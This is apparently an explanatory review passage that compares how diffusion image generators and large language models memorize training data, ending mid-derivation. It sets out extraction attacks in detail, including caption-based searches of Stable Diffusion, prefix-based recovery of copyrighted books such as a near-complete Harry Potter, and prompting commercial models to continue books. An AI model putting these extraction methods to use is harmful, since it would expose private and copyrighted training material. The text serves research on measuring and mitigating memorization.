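# How diffusion image generators and large language models memorize training data: a comparison of mechanisms

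## How do the two kinds of model generate, and what counts as memorization?

A machine learning model has memorized a training example if it can reproduce that example exactly or nearly so. Large language models, which write text, and diffusion models, which turn a written prompt into an image, both memorize some of their training data. A language model given the opening lines of a novel may continue with the novel's next paragraph, and an image generator given the caption of a news photograph may return that photograph. Because developers collect training data largely from the web, including private and copyrighted material, memorization raises legal as well as technical questions.

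A typical language model writes from left to right and doesn't revise earlier words, while a diffusion model works on the whole image at once and revises it over dozens of steps. Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters for memorization.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, an autoregressive model gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule picks one entry, the new token joins the sequence, and the computation runs again. During training the true next token is already there in the text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

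loss = −log q(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is 0 when the model gives the true token a probability of 1, about 0.7 when the probability is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over the training set. The loss falls whether the weights encode a general rule that predicts the token or the specific passage that contains it.

The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of memorization on this quantity. Small differences in per-token probability compound over a passage. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a 50-token passage about once in 200 tries, and at 0.99 per token about three times in five.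 The output also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one continuation, while top-k decoding draws at random from the k most probable tokens.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the original model) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions. From each token's vector a head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values:

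softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of a key. A mask blocks all later positions, so that a prediction depends only on text already written. The original model had eight heads in each layer, and Vaswani and colleagues observed that individual heads came to perform different tasks.

The attention step is followed by a feed-forward network, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. In the original model, it expands the position's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and projects the result back down to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate units is called a neuron. A neuron becomes active when the input matches the pattern in its incoming weights, and then adds its own vector to the output. Attempts to locate a memorized passage in a language model, known as localization, usually attribute it to particular heads, MLP layers, neurons or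 single weights.

### Removing noise from an image

A diffusion model learns from damaged images. In training, a program takes an image x₀, picks a step t at random, and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

The number aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows, so that early steps leave the image almost clean and the last ones leave almost nothing but noise. The network receives xₜ, the step number and the caption, and its output is an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The loss is the squared distance between ε̂ and ε. (Up to a scaling factor, this estimate is also an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-probability of noisy data.)

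To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise. It subtracts the estimated noise from xₜ and rescales the result to get a guess at the finished picture, moves a little way towards that guess, then repeats with slightly less noise. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used 50 such steps for each image. A diffusion model normally produces different pictures from the same prompt when the starting noise differs, so the starting noise provides the variety that random choice of tokens provides in a language model.

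Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator used in most research on image memorization, runs the diffusion process in a compressed space. The design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An autoencoder, trained beforehand, shrinks each image to a smaller array called a latent. Diffusion operates on these latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image of 512 by 512 pixels has nearly 800,000 colour values, while its latent has 16,384 numbers.

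The prompt enters the denoising network through cross-attention. A text encoder converts the prompt into a text embedding, which is a series of vectors. The denoising network is a U-Net, a convolutional network that processes the image at several resolutions. It applies the same attention formula as a transformer, except that the queries come from the image and the keys and values come from the text, so each region of the image can draw on different words. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the U-Net at about 860 million parameters and the text encoder at 123 million. Research on localization in image models uses the same vocabulary as research on language models, but in some image studies a "neuron" is an output unit of a cross-attention value layer, which handles text, rather than a unit inside an MLP.

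Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt too loosely, and most text-to-image systems strengthen it with classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed. During training the program now and then replaces the caption with an empty one, so that a single network learns to denoise both with and without a text. At each step of generation the network runs twice, and the program combines the two noise estimates:

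guided estimate = ε̂(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε̂(xₜ, c) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅)]

Here c is the prompt, ∅ the empty prompt and w the guidance weight. The bracket is the difference the prompt makes to the estimate. With w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is the ordinary estimate for that prompt. Image generators normally use a weight above 1, which amplifies the prompt's effect and pushes the picture away from what the model would have generated without it. (Ho and Salimans use a weight smaller by one, but their formula is equivalent.) According to *Generative Models* (2026), another textbook, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted the method.

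Guidance increases the fidelity of generated images but reduces their diversity. Ho and Salimans compare it to sampling at low temperature, a setting that makes a generator favour its most probable outputs. Language models have that setting too. Users can make the output of either kind of model less varied without changing its weights, so a count of reproduced training examples always depends partly on how the experimenters ran the model.

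### What counts as memorization

The clearest case is verbatim memorization, in which the model reproduces a training passage token for token, or a training image with almost pixel-perfect accuracy. Images can also be memorized in part. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that some prompts reproduced a furniture advertisement exactly except for the colour of the carpet. The training set contained many versions of the picture that differed only in the carpet, and the model had memorized everything they shared. Webster called such outputs template verbatims. Template memorization is now the usual term for reproducing only part of a training image, such as its background or one object. The copied image may also have a different caption from the one in the prompt, in which case a researcher has to search the training set to find it.

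Memorization in this sense is narrower than knowledge. A language model that can give the date of a battle in its own words has learned a fact, but it has memorized an encyclopedia entry only if it can reproduce the entry's wording. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for images, using a photograph of a car as its example. Removing the memorized photograph should leave the model able to draw cars, including ones that look rather like that one, while removing the concept would leave it unable to draw any. Imitating a painter's style is not memorization either, since a picture can share the style without copying any of the paintings. The distinction is less clear for famous single works, because a model can hardly learn what Hokusai's *Great Wave* looks like without becoming able to draw something close to it.

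Memorization also differs from extraction. A model has memorized an example if its weights encode it, and extraction occurs when someone runs the model and it outputs a memorized example. Cooper and colleagues show that a model can memorize text without outputting it, and can output training text it has not memorized. The most obvious example of the second case is when the prompt contains the text and an instruction to repeat it. A model can also reproduce short stretches of text because the phrasing is predictable. When they gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, it completed the next ten tokens correctly about 24% as often for articles outside its training data as for articles inside it. They therefore count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than it gives to comparable text from outside the training data.

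A model may have memorized a passage that nobody will ever see it produce. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that generation probabilities above a threshold as low as 10⁻²⁷ could indicate memorization in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. No feasible number of tries would produce a passage that improbable. Definitions of extraction such as (n, p)-discoverable extraction therefore specify a number of tries and a required probability of success.

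### Exact matches and the SSCD score

A language model's tokens come from a finite list, so a computer can check whether two passages match exactly without judging their meaning. Researchers can allow a small number of differences to catch near-copies, such as one with a changed comma. They can also get the probability of a match directly from the model.

Exact matching does not work for images. Pixel values vary almost continuously, and a latent diffusion model passes every image through a lossy decoder, so even a copy that looks perfect will differ from the original in nearly every pixel. Studies therefore have to set a threshold for how close an image must be to count as a copy. Webster at first measured closeness by the average squared difference between pixels. This wrongly flagged plain textures and empty backgrounds as copies, which he had to remove by hand, and it missed obvious copies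 that were cropped slightly differently or had small distortions. Diffusion models also do not give the probability of a particular image as directly as language models give the probability of a text, so studies mostly generate images and compare them.

The usual remedy is the SSCD score, introduced by Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2022) in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*. They built it at Meta for content moderation, to recognize banned pictures that users edit and upload again. They count two images as copies only if both derive from the same two-dimensional source, so two tourists' photographs of one tower are not copies. The method uses a network that turns each image into a short vector. The network is trained on altered versions of each picture (cropped, flipped, blurred, recoloured, overlaid with text or emoji) to produce similar vectors for versions of the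 same picture and dissimilar vectors for different pictures. A further term in the loss pushes neighbouring vectors apart, which makes distances comparable across the whole collection, so a single threshold works for all images. The score is the cosine similarity of two images' vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

Studies of diffusion models usually count a generated image as a copy if its similarity score with a training image is above 0.7. The exact threshold matters little for verbatim memorization, because the average scores for memorized and ordinary images are far apart. Kowalczuk and colleagues measured an average of 0.90 between memorized images and the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates from their captions, and 0.17 for ordinary training captions.

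SSCD is less reliable for template copies, which reproduce only part of a training image. A changed carpet can pull the score below 0.7 even when the rest of the room is an exact copy, and Kowalczuk and colleagues warn that SSCD fails to quantify this kind of replication correctly. *MONET* (2026), a paper on a large image dataset, reports using SSCD to remove 5.22 million duplicates that a simpler filter had missed, but it also shows false alarms, in which different images built on a common template scored as duplicates. Published figures for image memorization are therefore most trustworthy for verbatim copies. No one has established that a score of 0.7 is as demanding a standard as 50 matching tokens, so comparing the percentages for images and text is not enough to show that one kind of model memorizes more than the other.

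### Four meanings of "mechanism"

The "mechanism" of memorization can mean what causes it, how the model stores the example, what triggers its reproduction, or how the model reproduces it. Diffusion image generators and large language models may share some of these mechanisms but not others. For instance, repeated examples might cause memorization in both kinds of model, while the two store those examples quite differently.

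A model memorizes a particular photograph and not millions of others because of its training data and how it was trained. Experimenters can study these causes by comparing memorized examples with the rest of the training set, or by training models on deliberately altered data.

Storage is how the trained weights hold a memorized example, which might sit in a few neurons or be spread over most of the network. The natural test is to delete or change some weights and see whether the example can still be recovered.

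A trigger is an input that makes a model reproduce a memorized example. For a language model it is typically the preceding passage, and for an image generator it is typically the original caption or a few words of it. The image company Midjourney once banned prompts containing "Afghan" because they led to near-copies of a famous copyrighted portrait of an Afghan girl. Wen and colleagues report that other prompts still produced the picture. The ban had blocked one trigger without removing the image from the model. Testing a model only with the original caption cannot show whether an image has been removed or only that trigger has been blocked.

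Reproduction is the computation that leads from the trigger to the copy. In a language model, each correct token becomes part of the input for the next, so once a recitation has begun correctly, the text already generated helps the model predict the rest. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) mathematically derives a comparable process for diffusion models, assuming an ideal denoiser and a very low training loss on one caption and its image. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, the estimate made with the caption already approximates the training image, while the estimate made without a caption is close to the average of all training images. Guidance multiplies the difference between the two. Both estimates at the next step take the result as input, so the caption comes to influence even the estimate made without it. If both estimates end up at the training image,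 the output reproduces it.

The derivation fits Webster's earlier finding that, in Stable Diffusion, captions of memorized images produced a recognizable copy after a single step, while other captions produced a blur. It also explains why, as Wen and colleagues observed, a memorized caption leads to the same picture whatever the starting noise. But real networks are not ideal denoisers, and Kim and colleagues caution that the two estimates can also move closer together without the training image appearing.

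## How is training data extracted, and how much comes out?

To extract training data, an attacker has to make a model output a training example and then recognize it. With image generators, recognizing it is the harder part, because the attacker has to search through many images, nearly all of them new, often without a training set to compare them with. With language models, the attacker usually starts from a known passage, so a copy is easy to spot, and the main question is how often the model will produce one.

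### Looking for repeated images

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, devised the attack that later work on image generators builds on. Their main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, which they reported was trained on 160 million images. They expected the model to have memorized duplicated pictures first, so they began by finding these. Because comparing all pairs of images pixel by pixel would have taken too much computation, they used CLIP, a network that turns an image into a short vector describing its content, and treated images with very similar vectors as near-duplicates. They then generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images, 175 million in all.

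A memorized caption keeps giving the same picture when the starting noise changes, so Nasr and colleagues compared the 500 pictures generated for each caption with one another and flagged the caption if at least ten were nearly identical. Simple pixel distance was misleading because many unrelated pictures shared a grey background. They instead cut each picture into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of corresponding tiles, so two pictures counted as nearly identical only if they matched closely in every tile.

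They then compared the flagged pictures with the training images. They found 94 copies within a fixed pixel distance, and 109 when they judged by eye. Detection was most reliable for the most repetitive outputs, where the researchers could pick out 50 memorized images without a false alarm. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the others showed products for sale, logos or posters.

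The search extracted 94 copies from 350,000 captions, a rate of about 0.03%, even though it used captions from the most duplicated images in the training set. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 near-copies in that set. Because the search targeted duplicated images, it can't show that rarer ones are safe. Nasr and colleagues therefore also tested images whose CLIP vectors lay unusually far from all others. They extracted none of the 10,000 most extreme outliers from Stable Diffusion, but 3 of 500 from Imagen, Google's unreleased generator. Each of those three appeared only once in Imagen's training data, so a model can memorize an image that isn't duplicated, although duplication makes memorization much more likely.

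Imagen also reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. Nasr and colleagues take this as a sign that it memorizes more than Stable Diffusion, and point out that Imagen is larger (2 billion parameters against 890 million) and trained for longer on less data. Any of these differences could be the reason. The gap between the extraction rates, 2.3% for Imagen and 0.03% for Stable Diffusion, also overstates the contrast, because Imagen was tested only on its top 1,000 captions, where extraction is most likely to succeed, while Stable Diffusion was tested on its top 350,000.

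Nasr and colleagues searched more thoroughly in a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs. They trained 16 diffusion models, each on a random half of the collection, generated about a million images without prompts, and compared them directly with the training set. A fixed distance limit failed again, since nearly everything it caught was blue sky or green landscape. They therefore counted a generated image as a copy only if it was much closer to its nearest training image than to its 50 nearest on average. This test found copies of 1,280 distinct training images, or 2.5% of the collection. A single model would presumably have yielded fewer. The researchers don't call the procedure an attack, because it requires the training set.

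The models' weights held traces of many more training images than the models reproduced. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues compared a model's loss on an image with the losses of other models, some trained with that image and some without. This identified over 70% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of unseen ones. Detecting that an image was in the training set is much easier than reproducing it, so the 70% is not an estimate of how much the models had memorized.

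### Cheaper attacks, and attacks without captions

Generating 500 finished pictures per caption takes a lot of computation. Webster used only one denoising step, because a memorized caption already gives a recognizable copy by then. For an attacker who can run the denoising network directly, he proposed measuring how much the network changes pure noise in that step. He computed this score once for the caption of each of the 2 million most duplicated images. For an attacker who sees only the output, he generated one-step pictures from four different starting noises and checked whether the same outlines appeared each time. This check works because copies have sharp edges in fixed places, while other one-step pictures are blurry.

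By Webster's count, the second method needs about 2,000 times fewer network evaluations than the attack by Nasr and colleagues. He extracted 71 exact copies from Stable Diffusion 1, roughly as many as the earlier attack had, along with 45 template copies and 37 images that matched a training image other than the one paired with the caption. He had already used the first method to narrow the captions for Stable Diffusion 1 to 30,000, so only his later experiments on version 2 test the second method alone.

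Both attacks start from captions in the training set. Hong, Oh and Sung (*MemBench*, 2024) searched for trigger prompts without those captions, while LAION, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion, was offline. Their program starts with a masked sentence and changes one word at a time. BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, suggests replacements, and the program picks one at random, favouring words that widen the gap between Stable Diffusion's noise estimates with and without the prompt. Wen and colleagues had shown that a large gap at the first step is a good sign of a memorized image. Hong and colleagues then generated pictures from the best prompts, used reverse image search to look for matches on the web, and had people check the results.

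Hong and colleagues collected 3,000 trigger prompts for Stable Diffusion 1 and 1,500 for Stable Diffusion 2, compared with the 345 and 218 that Webster had published. These are counts of prompts, not memorized images. Several prompts can produce the same image, and Hong and colleagues enlarged their collection by varying prompts that had already worked.

Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, search for memorized images without using text prompts. They take any starting image, add noise up to a chosen level, have the model remove it with an empty prompt, and repeat the process on the result for up to 10,000 cycles. If the model then restores almost the same picture for hundreds or thousands of cycles, they treat that picture as a candidate memorized image.

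The amount of noise determines which images appear. With little noise, the process ends in plain colours or moving stripes. More noise brings out logos and "image unavailable" placeholders, and still more brings out product photographs and furnished rooms. At the highest level, each cycle erases almost all of the previous image, so nothing persists. In one run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an unrelated photograph turned into a room with a yellow chair, which stayed for over 2,000 cycles. A reverse image search found the room on shopping sites, where sellers paste different artworks onto the same wall. During the run, the artwork kept changing but the room didn't, as one would expect of template memorization.

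Sharma and Martiniani also used their method to test whether a memorized image depends on its prompt. They steered the model to images that earlier studies had extracted, removed the prompt, and continued for 1,000 cycles. A portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, survived in four of five runs. The model could evidently keep restoring this picture without any text, so blocking the caption would not have removed it. Of the four other known copies they tested, one was just as stable, one survived in a single run, and two didn't survive in any. They had also used a guessed prompt to reach a rough version of the *Abbey Road* album cover that matched no single photograph, and this dissolved within a few cycles. A picture that persists is thus a good candidate for memorization, but memorized pictures may also dissolve.

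The method requires control over the noising and denoising steps, which commercial services that return only finished pictures don't give. Sharma and Martiniani show examples but give no total, so the share of memorized images their method finds is unknown. SIDE (Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method for models without prompts, also avoids captions. According to Sharma and Martiniani, SIDE sorts a model's own outputs into clusters and uses the cluster labels instead of prompts to steer generation, which requires training an additional classifier or fine-tuning the model.

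### How far do the image results extend?

Webster tested several other generators, mostly by reusing prompts that had worked on Stable Diffusion 1. Stable Diffusion 2, whose developers had removed duplicates before training, gave 21 template copies and either four exact copies (according to his table) or none (according to his text). DeepFloyd IF, also trained on deduplicated data, gave 15 template copies and 2 exact ones. Exact copies nearly disappeared, and template copies became less common. Webster attributes the remaining template copies to duplicate filters missing pictures that differ from each other in one region.

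These comparisons are suggestive, but the two versions of Stable Diffusion differed in more than deduplication. Prompts chosen for one model will also miss images that only another has memorized. Webster obtained 15 copies of all kinds from Midjourney v4, a commercial generator whose training data is secret, after trying about 100 prompts by hand. This proves that Midjourney v4 had memorized some images but gives little indication of how many. Fine-tuning on new pictures did not remove the old ones from Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion 1 adapted for photographic realism. It produced 90 exact copies, more than the original model.

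All these generators date from 2022 and 2023. Hong and colleagues covered two versions of Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF and Realistic Vision, and the cyclic attack of 2026 still used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a small CIFAR-10 model. The counts are evidence about how extraction works and about those models, but they are not estimates for the image generators people use now, which have different architectures and training sets.

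### Extraction from language models

The image attacks took their basic method, generating many outputs and then filtering for memorized ones, from work on text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had used it to extract training data from a language model in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They noticed that a model will repeat any text that the prompt contains, so they excluded such prompts.

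In the usual test today, called discoverable extraction, the experimenter splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with exactly the second part (the suffix). Researchers use this test more to measure memorization than to steal data, since whoever runs it must already have the text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and required the next 50 tokens to match. Extraction was more frequent with larger models, passages that occurred more often in the training data, and longer prefixes.

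Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, confirmed the first two effects. They tested Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but share the same training data and method, on 10,000 e-mails from the Enron corpus. With greedy decoding, the model with 1 billion parameters completed 0.76% of the e-mails correctly, the 2.8-billion model 1.3% and the 12-billion model 3.07%. Because the data and training method are held constant, this is much better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison between Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The percentages apply to Enron e-mails, not to the training data as a whole. In a separate test with phone numbers, extraction rose with the number of times a number appeared in the training data.

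### Allowing for several tries

Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, can miss passages that random sampling would extract. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix but ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token, and the continuation diverged from the training text. Had it chosen the correct one, every remaining token would have been right. With random sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, the model produced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2%, so a user who repeated the prompt would need about six tries on average.

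Hayes and colleagues therefore proposed (n, p)-discoverable extraction, which counts a passage as extractable if n independent tries reproduce the suffix at least once with probability at least p. Let p_z be the probability that a single try succeeds. One try fails with probability 1 − p_z, and all n fail with probability (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so the condition is

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p

Solving for n gives

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

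(The inequality turns round in the last step because log(1 − p_z) is negative.)

Suppose a model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9. Then p_z is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0052. For a 50% chance of at least one exact copy, n must be at least log 0.5 / log(1 − p_z), which comes to 135 tries. A 95% chance takes 580 tries. The number of tries depends heavily on the probability per token. At 0.99 per token, four tries are enough for a 95% chance, while at 0.8 even a 50% chance takes nearly 49,000.

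Instead of running all these tries, the experimenter can feed the prefix and the true suffix through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the correct tokens. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies agreed with it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the same formula works for language models that generate by diffusion, with p_z computed over the steps at which the model fills in the tokens.

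Allowing more tries raises the measured extraction rate considerably. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the rate rises from 1.3% with greedy decoding to a maximum of 9.04%, and for the 12-billion model it rises from 3.07% to 16.07%. The rate has a maximum because this decoding method never picks a token outside the top 40, so some suffixes can't appear. But greedy rates can also overstate how much a user could extract in only a few tries. If extraction has to be nearly certain (p = 0.999), the 2.8-billion model's rate reaches the greedy figure only after more than 169 tries per passage.

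The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between two models. Pythia 1B has a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but GPT-Neo has the higher rate at every number of tries that Hayes and colleagues tested.

With enough tries, a model might also produce a passage by luck. To see how often this happens, Hayes and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 e-mails that were not in the training data. With 500,000 tries per e-mail and p = 0.9, the rate was 0.3% for these e-mails, compared with 4.4% for the training e-mails.

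### Whole books

An average over a training set can hide works that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured memorization one book at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Half were a random sample, and the rest were a deliberate mix of popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

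Their procedure moves through a book ten characters at a time. At each position, it takes 100 tokens and computes the probability that the model, given the first 50 (the prefix), generates the other 50 (the suffix). They count a suffix as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted suffix.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorized only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages by this standard. Coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, but it was 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and essentially complete for George Orwell's *1984*. Even when only passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time were counted, coverage of *Harry Potter* was still 43%. Coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, stayed below 0.4% at the same probability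 levels.

In the book study, larger models generally memorized more, but models of similar size differed greatly. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B. DeepSeek and Qwen may not have been trained on the whole book, so the gap may reflect the data as well as the training method. The Llama models are a better comparison because Meta trained all of them on Books3, and newer versions usually memorized more than older ones of similar size. On *Sandman Slim*, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model had slightly higher coverage than Llama 3.1 70B at the strictest setting, though both were below 0.3%.

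Longer prefixes greatly increased extraction for some books. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50 tokens of context to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. A low figure with a short prefix can therefore mean that the model needs more context to reproduce the text. Coverage of some other books stayed near zero even with longer prefixes.

The researchers ran two checks for chance matches. They tested the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the training cutoff, and found nothing close to their threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Microsoft's Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 reproduced only famous quotations in the book, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama, which it had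 presumably memorized from other sources. A model's ability to recite passages from a book therefore doesn't prove that the book was in its training data.

High coverage alone doesn't make it practical to copy a book. Someone would need half the text to supply the prefixes, and might have to choose among a thousand continuations of the less probable passages without knowing which was right. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* as one continuous text. They gave Llama 3.1 70B a few opening words and let it continue, with at most the latest 3,000 tokens as context. They used beam search, which follows several continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable, so the result doesn't depend on chance. Their only intervention was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have ended the text. The output was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book,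 with a similarity of 0.992 out of 1. Apart from the opening words and the headings, the context contained only the model's own output, so the rest of the text can only have come from the weights. They stress that this is an extreme case, and most of the other books they tested would not be recoverable this way.

Outsiders can't read the token probabilities of commercial models in the same way, because companies offer these models as services. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 by asking them to continue books from a short opening phrase, then asking for more when the first continuation was close enough to the original text. The attempts succeeded in some cases and failed in others. These results show that a commercial service can leak long passages, but not how readily current services do, because the developers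 have since replaced all four models.

### When is a match evidence of memorization?

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use a statistical test to compare suspected training passages with unseen text, so that they don't mistake predictable phrasing for memorization. The experimenter computes the model's probability of producing each unseen passage and ranks the results. With 999 unseen passages and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, a suspected training passage counts as memorized only if its probability exceeds the tenth highest. Failing the test is inconclusive, since the model may have memorized the passage but need a different prompt to produce it.

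One study tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. With ten-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, and the test's false-alarm rate was 1.84%. With 50-token suffixes, those rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that overlapped with the training data. In ordinary prose, an exact 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorization, but a ten-token match is not.

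An unusual prompt can also invalidate evidence of memorization by supplying the content itself. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and treats success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to make Llama 2 13B produce a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They then did the same with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model could not have memorized that remark, so the prompt must have supplied it. Adversarial embeddings, which make an image generator produce a chosen picture, raise the same doubt and should also be tested on pictures the model never saw in training.

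Much of the text that passes the test is too improbable to extract in practice. By that test, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but Cooper and colleagues found that only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim with 95% probability within 100,000 tries per passage. They therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for passages that pass the test and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries.

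### Why the two sets of figures are not comparable

The table sets the main attacks side by side.

| Model and study | What the attacker supplies | Test for a match | Generations | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nasr and colleagues | Captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images | Small pixel distance, or inspection by eye | 500 per caption | 94 images (109 by eye) |
| 16 CIFAR-10 models, Nasr and colleagues | No prompt, but the training set for comparison | Closest training image is unusually close | About 1 million in total | 1,280 images (2.5%) |
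| Stable Diffusion 1, Webster | Captions of the 2 million most duplicated images | Small pixel distance, ignoring the variable region of templates | One denoising step per caption to select candidates | 71 exact and 45 template copies, 37 found by retrieval |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Sharma and Martiniani | Any image or noise, and control of the sampler | Output stops changing, then reverse image search | Up to 10,000 cycles per run | Examples, no total |
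| Pythia 2.8B, Hayes and colleagues | First 50 tokens of each of 10,000 e-mails | Next 50 tokens identical | One (greedy), or many | 1.3% (greedy), at most 9.04% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues (book study) | 50 tokens before each passage | Next 50 tokens identical | Up to 1,000 per passage on average, calculated without running them | 96.3% of *Harry Potter*, below 2% of most books |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different things, so they don't show that language models memorize far more than image generators. Nasr and colleagues tried only the most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, and a random sample would surely have given an even lower rate than 0.03%. The book researchers tried every part of each book, but half of their books were hand-picked. A novel also contains thousands of 50-token passages, and one such passage is not equivalent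 to a single image.

The attackers also gave the models different amounts of help. They prompted image models with a caption, which describes the picture in a few words but contains none of its pixels, and language models with a prefix, which is the actual text up to the point where the model takes over. The results for *Beloved* show how much difference a longer prefix can make. Giving an image model the top half of a photograph and asking for the rest would be a closer counterpart to prompting with a prefix.

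A less obvious difference lies in how rare a success each method can detect. Nasr and colleagues flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 pictures agreed, so a caption had to produce the same image about 2% of the time to be noticed. The book study counted passages that would appear once in a thousand tries, and the comparison with unseen text can detect memorization at far lower probabilities still. If Stable Diffusion produced some training image once in every thousand attempts, the attack on it would almost certainly have missed that image. Nobody can correct for this by reading off the image's probability, which standard diffusion models don't give directly. (Image generators that predict tokens one after another do give such a probability.)

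Comparisons within each kind of model are more reliable. In both kinds, repeated training examples are easier to extract. The effect of model size is well supported for text, because Hayes and colleagues could vary size while holding the data fixed. For images, the evidence comes largely from comparing Imagen with Stable Diffusion, which also differed in training data and training time.

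## Why are some training examples memorized and others not?

Duplication only partly explains memorization, since Imagen memorized a few pictures that had no duplicates and Stable Diffusion failed to reproduce most of the heavily duplicated pictures in its training set. Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss. For a diffusion model, one can calculate exactly which function has the lowest loss, and that function generates only copies of training images.

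### The ideal denoiser

Dividing a noisy image by √aₜ turns it into the original plus noise of standard deviation σ, so a network that estimates the noise also estimates the original. Many training images could have produced a given noisy input x, some more plausibly than others. Because the loss is a squared error, the best estimate is the average of all training images, each weighted by the probability that x came from it. For Gaussian noise this is

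D(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The weights are a softmax over the training images, the same function that turns attention scores into weights. The closest training image gets the largest weight, and its lead over the others grows as the noise decreases.

In the simplest case there are two "images", each a single number, at −1 and +1. The weight of +1 is then e^(2x/σ²) times the weight of −1, and the formula reduces to

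D(x) = tanh(x / σ²)

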